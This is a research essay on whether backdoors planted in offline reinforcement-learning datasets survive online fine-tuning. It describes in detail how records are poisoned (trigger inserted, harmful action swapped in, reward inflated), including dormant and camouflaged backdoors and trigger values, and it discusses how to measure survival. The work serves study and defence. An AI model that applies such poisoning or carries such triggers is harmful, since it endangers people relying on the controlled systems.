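# Do backdoor triggers planted in offline data survive online reinforcement learning?

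## Offline training, online fine-tuning and planted triggers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by seeking rewards. The agent classically learns from its own attempts, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, without acting in the environment. Developers often follow this with online fine-tuning, which is further training on experience that the agent collects by acting. The two stages together are called offline-to-online reinforcement learning. Anyone who can edit the offline dataset can alter its records to plant a backdoor, which is a learned link between a chosen pattern, the trigger, and misbehaviour. The agent then misbehaves whenever the trigger appears in what it observes and behaves normally the rest of the time.

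A developer who wants a program that keeps a car in its lane could start with D4RL, a public collection of datasets that includes about 100,000 records of driving in the simulator CARLA. Each record holds a small colour image of the road ahead, the controls the driver applied, and a reward for driving smoothly in the lane without crashing. The developer trains a policy on these records, then lets it practise in the simulator until it drives better. Suppose that, before the download, an attacker had tampered with one record in ten, adding a small white square to the corner of the image and replacing the controls with ones that take the car off the road. The developer doesn't know about the square, so it never appears in the simulator. After the program passes its tests and goes into use, the attacker shows it the square to try to make the car leave the road.

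The case is hypothetical, but Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) carried out most of it on this dataset in *BAFFLE*. They poisoned the records, trained agents on them and showed the agents the trigger, but did not fine-tune the agents online in the simulator.

### States, rewards and values

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. At each step the agent observes a state s, such as the camera image, takes an action a, such as a turn of the wheel, receives a reward r, and arrives in a next state s′. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually discounted as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is just below 1 so that later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

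A policy also determines which states the agent visits, and its visitation distribution describes how often the agent visits each one. For example, a car following a good lane-keeping policy spends nearly all its time between the lines and almost none off the road.

Many methods work through the action value, Q(s, a). This is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A single record cannot reveal that number, because it covers only one step. The Bellman equation gets round this by tying the value of one step to the value of the next, which gives every record a target:

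y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the current policy would choose in s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards y by reducing the squared difference between them. With a reward of 1, a γ of 0.99 and an estimate of 50 for the next step, the target is 50.5, so training would raise an estimate of 40 for (s, a). Nearly all of that target comes from the next-step estimate, so an error in the estimate for one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

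Actor-critic methods train two networks. The critic estimates Q, and the actor is the policy, which is trained to favour actions with high Q estimates. If the critic overestimates the value of an action, the actor learns to take it.

On-policy methods learn only from experience the current policy has just gathered. Off-policy methods can also use experience from other policies, including earlier versions of the same agent. They store past transitions, each of the form (s, a, r, s′), in a replay buffer and draw their training batches from it. An off-policy method becomes offline if the developer fills the buffer with a dataset and never adds to it, although Levine and colleagues warn that methods converted this way often perform badly.

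### Why developers train offline and then online

Learning by acting is slow and sometimes dangerous. Few people would let a half-trained policy drive a real car or treat a patient, and recordings of competent drivers and doctors already exist.

Recordings cover only the actions the driver took. To outperform the driver, the policy must sometimes choose other actions, and the critic has to estimate their values. Some of these estimates are too high, and because the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, it learns to choose the overestimated ones. An online agent corrects such an error by trying the action and observing the reward, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, but an offline agent cannot try the action during training.

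Offline methods therefore lean against actions that are missing from the data. Some keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning or CQL, works on the critic, adding a penalty to the usual squared error:

α × (average Q of the actions the policy favours − average Q of the actions in the dataset)

Training then lowers the estimated values of actions the policy tends to choose and raises those of actions in the data. The parameter α sets the strength of this adjustment. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy does not exceed its true value.

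This caution keeps the agent near what the dataset already shows. The quality of the dataset therefore limits what an offline method can achieve, which *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for an online stage. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, add that offline policies often fail in states the dataset does not cover. Levine and colleagues quantify the benefit of online interaction in a simple case, where the learner imitates correct answers and errs at a rate ε on familiar states. Over H steps, the bound on its mistakes grows with H²ε if it learns only from recorded states, and with Hε if it can also visit states itself and receive correct answers there. For a drive of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 40 and 0.2 mistakes, leaving aside a constant.

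Li and colleagues write the procedure as two equations. An offline algorithm turns the dataset D into an initial policy, π₀ = A_off(D). An online algorithm then starts from that policy and interacts with the environment M to produce the final one, π_N = A_on(M, D, π₀). The dataset appears in both equations because many online methods keep using it. For example, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, put the offline data in the replay buffer before online training starts. They describe pretraining followed by reinforcement learning as the predominant way to build capable policies, from language models to robots. The pretraining need not use rewards, and in their experiments the initial policy is trained to imitate recorded actions, which is called behavioural cloning.

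### How altered records create a backdoor

An attacker who edits a dataset wants the agent to take a harmful action, the planted action, in triggered states. In a triggered state, the trigger is present in what the agent observes, but the environment itself is unchanged. The attacker has to find a bad action and make it appear to earn a high reward in those states. Gong and colleagues explain that lowering the rewards of good actions would not be enough, because it discourages those actions without promoting any particular bad one.

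Very bad actions are scarce in the dataset because a reasonably competent policy usually produced the recordings. To find them, Gong and colleagues train a separate, weak agent on the same dataset to minimise its return, which requires no access to the environment. In the lane-keeping task, Carla-Lane, the weak agent scores −143, while the best agent trained on unpoisoned data scores 440.

The attacker then picks records at random and rewrites each one. Into the state goes the trigger, δ. The weak agent's choice, a_w, replaces the recorded action, and a high reward, r_h, replaces the recorded reward:

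(s, a, r) → (s + δ, a_w, r_h)

Gong and colleagues set r_h at the value that exceeds 75% of the rewards in the dataset. This is high enough to mislead the agent, whereas many extreme rewards would look suspicious.

The falsely high reward in a rewritten record raises the Bellman target, so the critic learns a high value for the planted action in triggered states, and the actor learns to choose that action. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later attack based on the same recipe, describes the same chain from inflated reward to raised value to harmful choice. The next state in the record can also mislead the critic. The poisoned transition in *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original next state, so the target credits the harmful action with the good position that the original driver's action had reached.

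Gong and colleagues' results suggest that CQL, a conservative training method, protects only a little, at most, against planted triggers. A 20-step trigger cut the return of CQL agents by 49.5% on average, while the averages for the nine algorithms they tested ranged from 44.0% to 65.3%. Zhao and colleagues argue that methods such as CQL do offer some protection because they lower the value of planted actions that look unlike anything in the recordings, so their own attack searches for harmful actions close to the recorded ones. But the penalty measures distance from the dataset, which includes the poisoned records, so the planted action in a triggered state counts as a recorded action.

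The main experiments poisoned 10% of the data in four tasks. In three of them, a simulated robot observes a list of sensor readings, and the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values. In the fourth, Carla-Lane, the trigger is a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels in a 48 × 48 image. The table gives averages over the nine algorithms.

| Task | Trigger | Return lost to poisoning, no trigger shown | Triggered return drop, 20-step trigger |
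|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3 of 11 readings | 9.6% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 3 of 17 readings | 0.3% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 3 of 17 readings | 3.0% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane (car) | White patch | 0.7% | 47.4% |

A developer would not notice the poisoning because, without the trigger, poisoned agents lose only 3.4% of their performance on average (middle column). In the last column, 100% means performing as badly as the weak agent. On Half-Cheetah, for instance, the CQL agent's return fell from 4,700 to 1,710, which is a drop of 58.9% on this scale because the weak agent scores −374. The trigger does little harm to clean agents. When Gong and colleagues showed it for one step in every 20, clean agents lost 3.3%, compared with 27.4% for poisoned agents.

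The averages can mislead because they include agents that performed poorly even without the trigger. In Carla-Lane, six of the nine poisoned agents scored between −34 and 221 without it, compared with 440 for the best clean agent. One of the six fell from −16 to −135, which enters the average as a 94% drop. The three agents that had learned to drive well lost 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1%, well below the headline average of 47.4%.

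Zhao and colleagues also reran BAFFLE as a baseline for their own attack, and reproduced only part of the original result. With single-step triggers every 10 steps on Half-Cheetah, the CQL agent's return fell to 2,944, close to the 3,048 that Gong and colleagues reported. With one 20-step trigger, it fell only from 4,695 to 4,576, whereas Gong and colleagues reported 1,710. A loss of 119 points is what the robot normally earns in about 25 steps, so in the rerun it seems to have stumbled for roughly as long as the trigger lasted and then recovered. In the original experiment, it lost the equivalent of more than 600 steps. Both groups found a working backdoor, but the damage from a short burst depends heavily on whether the agent can recover, and the 20-step figures are less certain than the existence of the backdoor.

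Later attacks need less poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues alter 5% of the records, choosing those where the critic's estimate is furthest from its Bellman target. On Walker2D, with triggers every 10 steps, this cut a CQL agent's score from 3,430 to 452. BAFFLE, which altered 10% of the records, cut the score from 3,402 to 1,336.

Behavioural cloning is also vulnerable, even though it has no rewards to falsify. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) took data from a car-racing game and added a 3 × 3 red patch to some of the frames in which the driver was accelerating, without changing any actions. When 2.31% of the dataset had the patch, the trained policy accelerated on 96% of the frames that showed it, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. In normal driving, the poisoned policy scored 839 and the clean policy scored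 841.

### What the attacker controls

In BAFFLE, the attacker can act both before training and after deployment. Before training, the attacker can alter records in the dataset or contribute new ones. Wang and colleagues describe an ordinary contributor to a crowdsourced collection, who needs only a 10% sample of the public data to train the weak agent. After deployment, the attacker can show the trigger, for example by placing a small sign on the road. A trigger does far more damage when it is well timed. Kalra and colleagues limited themselves to showing the red patch 100 times. When they spread these showings at random, the score fell from 833 to 795. When they saved them for moments at which the policy gave some other action a probability close to 1, it fell to −4,732.

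An attacker who uses BAFFLE has no influence between those two ends. The developer chooses the algorithm and runs the online stage in an environment with true rewards. The attacker described by Wang and colleagues also contributes camouflage records, which pair the trigger with good actions and so weaken the backdoor during training, and later requests their deletion. Once the developer removes the records' influence from the trained policy, the backdoor can take hold. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) instead considers an attacker who controls the simulator and can plant the backdoor while the agent trains in it. One agent trained that way waits at a junction for a turning car, but if it sees the trigger it drives on and hits the car. An attacker who controls only the dataset cannot alter the agent's online experience, so the backdoor has to survive training on it.

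Online fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. If the agent met the trigger during practice and took the planted action, it would earn a poor reward, and the critic could correct its estimate in the way Kumar and colleagues describe. But an agent can only learn from what it meets, and the developer does not know the trigger, so cannot deliberately include it in training. Gong and colleagues found that the backdoor largely survived further training on clean recordings, but their agents did not act while they learned. When a poisoned agent acts and learns from true rewards, does the planted behaviour disappear, or does it persist because training so rarely reaches the states where it would show?

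## What counts as survival and how it is measured

Researchers often report "mitigation" of backdoors, but they use the word for different results. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) reconstructs likely triggers, retrains the poisoned agent on data that includes them, and checks that the agent wins more games. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses planning to improve the agent's choices during use and leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The backdoor is still in that policy and could work again if the defender switched the planning off.

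### Erased, weakened and dormant backdoors

A backdoor is erased if the policy retains nothing of it. It is weakened if the trigger still raises the probability of the planted action, but by less than before. It is dormant if the trigger no longer works but the policy retains enough of the backdoor for it to return easily.

A tester who knows the trigger can show it to the agent repeatedly and measure the attack success rate, which is how often the agent responds with the planted action. If the rate has fallen but is still higher than a clean agent's, the backdoor is weakened. If it is no higher than a clean agent's, the backdoor may be either erased or dormant, and the tester needs further tests to tell which.

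One way to test whether a backdoor has survived is to retrain the agent briefly on a few poisoned examples and see how fast the backdoor comes back. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, did this with image classifiers. They planted backdoors, applied published removal methods, and then retrained each model for five epochs on 1,000 images. Only a few of these images had the trigger, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. The removal methods had cut the attack success rate to very low levels, but all the treated models quickly regained the backdoor. For two of the best methods, the rate rose back to about 82% and 85% on average. It stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor, so the retraining was too brief to plant a new one.

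Min and colleagues also designed a removal method that reconstructs likely triggers and moves the model's parameters further from those of the backdoored model. It kept the attack success rate low after the retraining in various settings, as did fine-tuning the model on triggered images with their correct labels. An agent that happens to encounter the trigger during online training gets a similar correction from its true rewards.

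Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, instead identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor and compared their activity on triggered images, using a scale on which a clean model scores 0 and the untreated backdoored model scores 1. Treated models still scored high when their attack success rate was close to zero, and small changes to the trigger made it work again. However, a test with altered triggers needs a clean model for comparison. The first method Min and colleagues used to search for alterations that would revive a backdoor also fooled clean models.

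Both groups worked with image models or models that link images to text, so their results show that dormancy is possible, but not how common it is among fine-tuned agents. The results do show that a low attack success rate is weak evidence of erasure. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) counts a backdoor as eradicated once enough honest training has pushed the attack success rate below a chosen threshold, so dormant backdoors would also count as eradicated.

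An attacker can also make a backdoor dormant from the start. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes one that does not respond to its trigger until the developer fine-tunes the model on harmless data, and Wang and colleagues' backdoor activates when the developer deletes the camouflage records. So a developer who finds no response to the trigger before the online stage still has to test again afterward.

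### Attack success rate

When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, the attack success rate is the share of trigger presentations that lead to the planted action. If the tester shows the trigger 200 times and the agent takes the planted action 150 times, the rate is 75%. Steering angles and motor forces vary continuously, so an agent will almost never reproduce the planted action exactly. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou et al., 2025) therefore counts a success when the agent's action is within a tolerance ε of the planted one, with ε set at 0.05. If the planted steering command is 0.50, a command of 0.48 counts as a success and one of 0.44 does not. Fine-tuning could therefore shift the agent's response slightly and reduce the measured rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero, even though the trigger still makes the car leave the road.

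The attack success rate should also be reported with the agent's performance when the trigger is absent. In one of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, an attack on a hopping robot succeeded on 99.4% of trigger presentations, but without the trigger the robot reached only 21.8% of its target performance, so it would fail ordinary tests. Performance without the trigger also matters when judging a remedy, because fine-tuning that lowers the attack success rate by ruining the policy does not produce a usable agent.

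### Triggered return and the two drops

Some attacks have no single planted action. The one that Gong and colleagues plant varies with the state, so they measure the damage to the agent's return instead. Let R be the average return without the trigger and R_trigger the average return when the tester shows it, which is the triggered return. There are two common ways to express the triggered return drop:

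absolute drop = R − R_trigger

relative drop = (R − R_trigger) / |R|

These metrics measure harm, which depends on the task as well as the backdoor. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and planted a backdoor that fires the main engine. Repeated triggers took the agent's score from 244 to −883, a relative drop of 462%, while a policy that acts at random scores −175. In another task, an agent could take the planted action just as often and lose little of its score. Fine-tuning might also teach an agent to recover from the planted action without taking it less often, which would shrink the drop in score but leave the attack success rate unchanged.

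A further difficulty is that online fine-tuning is supposed to raise R, so the baseline moves. Suppose an agent has these returns before and after fine-tuning:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return without the trigger | 100 | 150 | up 50% |
| Triggered return | 40 | 60 | up 50% |
| Relative drop | 60% | 60% | none |
| Absolute drop | 60 | 90 | up 50% |

The agent has become better at its task, but the trigger still reduces its return by the same proportion. All three figures are correct, but each could suggest a different conclusion if read alone. The higher triggered return could suggest that the agent has partly recovered, the unchanged relative drop that nothing has changed, and the larger absolute drop that the backdoor now does more damage.

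Gong and colleagues summarise their fine-tuning experiment on clean recordings by the change in triggered return, which rose by 3.4%, 8.1% and 1.2% in three tasks and fell by 0.9% in the fourth. Changes this small suggest that the backdoor persisted, but measuring how much of it persisted also requires the change in R.

A change in the baseline, the return without the trigger, can also make a backdoor appear to grow. When Wang and colleagues retrained one walking robot's policy after deleting the camouflage, its return with the trigger barely changed, from 1,822 to 1,777. Its return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654, so the relative drop caused by the trigger went from −6% to 33%. The returns alone don't show whether the planted action became more frequent or the agent improved everywhere else.

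Percentages from different papers may not be comparable either. Wang and colleagues say their relative drop matches the measure Gong and colleagues use, but Gong and colleagues divide the drop by the gap between the agent's original return and the weak agent's return, rather than by the original return alone. One of their driving agents fell from 31 to 7, a 77% drop relative to 31. They report 13.8%, because the weak agent scores −143 and the 24-point drop is therefore divided by 174.

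### Clean agents as controls

A trigger can disturb even an agent that has no backdoor, because it overwrites part of what the agent observes. To separate this disturbance from the backdoor's effect, the tester has to show the same trigger to a clean agent. Gong and colleagues measured losses of 3.3% for clean agents and 27.4% for poisoned ones, so the backdoor accounts for about 24 percentage points. The disturbance was 4.0% for the robots and 1.3% for the car, where the trigger covers less of the observation. A fully successful remedy would reduce the poisoned agents' loss to the clean agents' level, not necessarily to zero.

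Attack success rates need the same control. In the car-racing experiment by Kalra and colleagues, the clean policy had a rate of 31% because accelerating, the attack's target action, is often the right thing to do. A poisoned policy whose rate fell from 96% to 31% would therefore show no visible sign of the backdoor.

The clean agent must then go through the same fine-tuning as the poisoned one, because fine-tuning changes agents in ways unrelated to backdoors. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) tracked a hopping robot over a million steps of fine-tuning. Its performance fell sharply at first, then recovered and ended higher than it started. Someone who tested a poisoned agent during a similar early drop could mistake a general loss of skill for a change in the backdoor.

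Fine-tuning may also make an agent more or less sensitive to odd observations, so isolating the backdoor's effect requires a comparison with clean agents that had the same fine-tuning. Suppose that after fine-tuning the poisoned agents lose 15% when they see the trigger, down from 27.4%. If the fine-tuned clean agents lose 12%, only 3 points can be attributed to the backdoor. If they lose 1%, 14 points can, which is more than half of the original effect.

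Wang and colleagues ran a control of this kind for the deletion of records. They deleted an equal number of clean trajectories and retrained the policy. In one hopping-robot setting, the absolute drop was 244 after they deleted clean trajectories and 934 after they deleted the camouflage, so retraining on less data explains little of the increase.

### Trigger schedules and random seeds

The measured damage depends on how the tester spaces the trigger, even when the number of triggered steps is the same. Gong and colleagues tested a walking robot, trained with conservative Q-learning, in runs of 1,000 steps. When they showed the trigger for one step in every 50, or 20 steps in total, the robot's return rose slightly, from 3,507 to 3,651. When they showed it for 20 steps in a row, the return fell to 1,656. A robot can correct a single bad movement more easily than a long series of them.

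The trigger schedule can determine whether a backdoor appears to have grown or shrunk. Wang and colleagues tested another walking-robot policy before and after they deleted the camouflage. The relative drop rose from 4.0% to 25.2% with a single 10-step trigger, but fell from 34.6% to 1.8% with one triggered step in every 50. A study of fine-tuning should therefore test more than one schedule and use the same schedules before and after.

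Attack success can also vary by chance between agents trained on the same data, because the random seed determines each network's starting values. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an average success rate of 55.6% for an earlier attack, SleeperNets, on the video game Q*bert, with a standard deviation of 39.3 points. With that spread, an average over three seeds, the number used in both *UNIDOOR* and *Angel or Demon*, would have a standard error of about 23 points. If the tester compared two separately trained groups, a fall from 56% to 35% after fine-tuning could easily be chance. Measuring the same agents before and after fine-tuning removes part of this noise.

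Gong and colleagues average 100 test runs for each agent, which reduces the effect of chance in the environment but does not show how another agent trained on the same poisoned data would behave.

### How much training, and how much exposure

A backdoor that survives a hundred training steps may not survive a million, so several researchers measure how long it lasts. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) defines γ-survivability as the largest number of model updates after poisoning stops during which the attack success rate stays above a threshold γ. Its experiments cover 14 updates with a threshold of 50%, so a backdoor that survives all 14 scores 14 even if it would have lasted longer.

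The same backdoor can count as short-lived or very persistent depending on the threshold. *STAIN-FL* (2026) studies federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model in rounds. After the attack ended, one backdoor was above 50% accuracy for only 3 rounds but above 25% for 382. The threshold also has to be above the clean rate. At a threshold of 25%, Kalra and colleagues' clean policy, which has a rate of 31%, would count as having a permanent backdoor.

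The number of training steps is not enough to measure a backdoor's survival in an agent that learns by acting, because most steps may have nothing to do with the trigger. *BACKDOORL* (2021) reports that 500 extra epochs of fine-tuning on normal episodes barely changed a backdoored agent's win rate, and suggests that such episodes rarely contain the trigger.

A study needs to report how many triggered states the agent encountered during online fine-tuning and how often it took the planted action there, because the attack success rate alone doesn't show whether the backdoor withstood direct correction. Two agents could both have an attack success rate of 90% after fine-tuning. Suppose the first trained for a million steps without encountering a triggered state. Its result shows only that learning in other states left its response to the trigger intact. Suppose the second trained for 10,000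 steps and encountered 500 triggered states. If it took the planted action in most of them and received the true, poor rewards, its backdoor withstood direct correction, which is a much stronger form of survival. If an agent learns from a replay buffer, the study should also report how often transitions from triggered states entered its training batches, because the agent can't learn from transitions that are never sampled.

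## How often online exploration meets the trigger

The case for expecting a backdoor to survive online fine-tuning has three premises:

1. An agent exploring online rarely or never visits triggered states.
2. Online updates come from the states the agent visits.
3. Behaviour that receives no update does not change.

If all three are true, the agent finishes fine-tuning with its response to the trigger intact, however much it has improved elsewhere.

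Researchers applied this reasoning to classifiers before agents. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, studied image and speech networks whose backdoors relied on neurons that clean inputs left inactive. Fine-tuning by gradient descent changes only the weights of neurons that at least one training input activates, so fine-tuning on clean data should leave the backdoor intact. *BAN* (2024) gives the same explanation. *BACKDOORL* (2021) extended the reasoning to agents and conjectured that fine-tuning cannot make an agent fully forget how to lose because the trigger is "seldom seen in a normal trajectory". The reasoning did not always hold even for classifiers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, clean fine-tuning left a traffic-sign backdoor with a success rate of 92%, but cut the rate for a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to zero.

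Later work often assumes the first premise in its definitions. *PNAct* (2025), which attacks agents trained under safety limits, divides states into normal and backdoor states and treats the trigger as absent from the normal ones. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumes in its proofs that triggered and normal states never overlap, because a state in both sets would have two conflicting rewards. It adds that an attack can still work in practice if triggered states are "sufficiently rare" during training. This remark is about planting a backdoor, since the attacker interferes while the agent trains. But rarity also helps a planted backdoor last, because in both cases true rewards seldom conflict with the false ones.

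*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for agents that control radio networks, relies on two such assumptions. The poisoned policy matches the clean one in every state the clean policy visits, and the trigger changes observations only in directions outside the space that clean observations span. Under those assumptions, the trigger never appears during online training without an attacker, and the policy shows no misbehaviour to correct. Whether they hold in a particular environment depends on the trigger.

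### An exact case: the lookup table

The argument is easiest to check for an agent that stores its action values in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. After each step, Q-learning changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far the entry moves towards its target, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The lecture notes *Q-Learning* set the learning rate to zero for every state-action pair except the one the agent has just tried, so each update changes only that pair's entry.

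Suppose an agent trained on the poisoned dataset has a Q-table with values of 90 for the planted action and 50 for the correct action in a triggered state. If the agent then trains online for a million steps without entering that state, neither value changes. An agent that picks the higher value will therefore take the planted action the first time the attacker shows the trigger. Q-learning's convergence guarantee does not apply, because it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

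A Bellman update uses the value of the next state to change the value of the current one, so it cannot correct the triggered state's own value entries until the agent visits that state.

If a tabular agent updates only the states it visits and never meets the trigger online, its behaviour in triggered states does not change. This is less certain for the neural networks that developers fine-tune. A network uses the same parameters for many states, so training in one state can change behaviour in another. A replay buffer that still holds the offline data can also update the agent on triggered states without any new visit. Both effects matter less if the agent meets the trigger during online training.

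### The chance of at least one meeting

Let p be the chance that the agent meets the trigger on any one step. It misses the trigger on all N steps with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one meeting is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per step, p | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | 10,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

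A million-step run probably won't include a trigger that appears on average once in ten million steps, but it will almost certainly include one that appears once in a hundred thousand. Runs of this length are realistic. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned agents for one million steps on one task and five million on another. Over five million steps, even the rarer trigger has a 39% chance of appearing at least once.

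On average, the agent meets the trigger N × p times, which over a million steps is 0.1, 1 and 10 times in the three rows. One meeting may not be enough to change the agent's response, so the chance of at least one meeting is an upper limit on the chance that online training corrects the backdoor through direct experience.

The formula assumes that p is the same on every step and that steps are independent, but neither is quite true. Successive observations resemble each other, so an object that comes into view tends to stay there for a while. Suppose the trigger is present on one step in 100,000 on average, but always for 50 steps at a time. On average, a million steps still contain ten triggered steps, but only 0.2 separate appearances of the trigger. The chance of at least one appearance is then about 18%, far below the near certainty in the table. If the environment draws a new layout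 at the start of each episode, and the trigger is part of the layout, it makes more sense to apply the formula to episodes than to steps.

The chance p also changes as the policy changes. A clumsy agent falls over, spins and wanders into places that a competent one avoids, so some triggers are more likely early in fine-tuning and others are more likely once the agent is good at its task. If p_t is the chance that the agent meets the trigger at step t, given that it has not met it before, then the chance of at least one meeting in N steps is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). A developer who measures p only with the final policy could therefore misjudge the chance for the whole run.

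An attacker has a reason to keep p low, because a trigger that turns up by accident makes the agent misbehave in ordinary tests. But tests are often much shorter than training, so a trigger can be rare enough to go unnoticed in tests and still appear during training. Gong and colleagues tested each robot in 100 runs of up to 1,000 steps, or at most 100,000 steps. A trigger with p = 10⁻⁵ has a 37% chance of never appearing in that many steps, and if it did appear for one step, the robot might recover before anyone noticed. In a million steps of fine-tuning, the same trigger would appear about ten times.

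### Triggers that an environment can and cannot produce

When p is exactly zero, the formula gives zero however long training lasts. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) call a trigger in-distribution if it is a pattern in an observation the environment can produce, and simple if the environment cannot produce that observation. They trained an agent to play the video game Boxing, using a greyed-out top left corner of the screen as a simple trigger. The agent's average score was 52 without the grey corner and −60 with it. The game never draws that corner grey, so the agent would never have met its trigger in ordinary play.

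The trigger in BAFFLE's driving images is a white patch. The simulator draws roads and cars but no floating squares, so online exploration seems unlikely to produce the exact patch. But an observation only has to be close enough to the trigger to set off the planted behaviour, and a patch of very bright sky in the same corner might come close.

An observation can also look ordinary and still be unreachable. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a missing tile in the wall of the game Breakout as a trigger. Missing tiles are normal in Breakout, but in practice the game's mechanics do not produce this one. Vyas and colleagues tested a filter from Bharti and colleagues (2022) that removes whatever lies outside the space of clean observations. The filter erased a white square from the corner of the screen but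 left the missing tile in place. Vyas and colleagues call the tile an in-distribution trigger because it resembles normal play, but it would be a simple trigger by Ashcraft and Karra's formal definition. Ashcraft and Karra's definition is the one that matters for online training, because an agent practising in the unmodified game would not meet this trigger.

#### Sensor readings

Some triggers that overwrite sensor readings use values that can never occur during exploration, while others use values that occur often. Ma and colleagues list the trigger values for 53 backdoors in 11 tasks. Their attacker alters the agent's experience during training, but an attacker could also put the same values into an offline dataset. The last column of the table below follows from the simulators' rules.

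| Task | Reading | Trigger value | Does normal practice produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | Cart velocity | 100 | No, the cart never moves nearly that fast |
| CartPole | Cart position | −4.8 | No, the episode ends once the cart passes −2.4 |
| Lunar Lander (land a spacecraft) | Horizontal position | 1.5 | No, the episode ends at 1.0 |
| Lunar Lander | Angle | 3.14 | Only if the craft turns upside down |
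| MountainCar (drive out of a valley) | Velocity | 0.07 | Possibly, since this is the top speed |
| MountainCar | Position | −0.07 | Yes, the car passes this point on the way to the goal |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link chain) | Cosine of the first link's angle | 1 | Yes, when the link hangs straight down, close to where episodes start |
| Lunar Lander | Contact sensor of one leg | 0 | Yes, on almost every step before landing |

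CartPole's documentation allows cart positions up to 4.8 in either direction, but the simulator ends the episode once the cart passes 2.4, so the agent never encounters the position of −4.8 during online exploration. A developer therefore cannot rely on a sensor's published range to determine which values the agent will encounter.

The contact sensor, at the bottom of the table, reads 0 whenever the leg is off the ground. A trigger that sets it to 0 changes nothing during flight, so the agent cannot distinguish a triggered state from a normal one until the leg touches down. If the planted action is harmful in flight, fine-tuning will constantly penalize it. Ma and colleagues found that fine-tuning gradually lowered the attack success rate in Acrobot but did not eliminate the backdoor. In that environment, online exploration can reach or approach all the listed values.

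When readings vary continuously, counting only exact matches to the trigger probably underestimates p. The cosine of an Acrobot link's angle is almost never exactly 1, but a network would probably respond to 0.9999 in much the same way. p therefore depends on how far a reading can differ from the trigger before the agent stops taking the planted action.

#### Combinations of ordinary values

This tolerance matters even more when a trigger combines several readings. Gong and colleagues set three velocities to their median values to make the trigger inconspicuous. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the chance that exploration meets the trigger depends on how often all three occur together.

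How often the agent meets the trigger depends heavily on how closely the velocities must match it. Suppose the backdoor responds when all three velocities are within narrow bands around their medians, and each band holds 1% of that velocity's readings. If the readings vary independently, the probability p of meeting the trigger on a given step is 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶, which gives a 63% chance of meeting it at least once in a million steps. If each band holds 5% of the readings, p rises to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ and the agent meets the trigger about 125 times in a million steps. If each holds 0.1%, p falls to 10⁻⁹ and the chance of meeting it at all is 0.1%.

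The parts of a running robot do not move independently, however, so a regular gait could bring all three velocities close to their medians at the same time on every stride, or never. Gong and colleagues' poisoned robots lost little performance when the trigger wasn't deliberately presented. This suggests that accidental activations were rare or too brief to matter, but doesn't show which. A developer who knew the trigger could find out by recording a clean agent and counting how often its readings come close to the trigger values.

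In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in an automated car trained to smooth out traffic jams. The trigger is a particular combination of positions and speeds among the surrounding cars, which a malicious driver in front can produce by speeding up or braking. They required the speeds to be physically possible and the gaps to be large enough for real vehicles, and they preferred values close to those in genuine traffic. Other drivers could produce the same combination by accident, so p is above zero. The backdoors reduced total reward in normal driving by at most 1%, which again suggests that accidental activations were rare or did little harm.

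#### An opponent's moves

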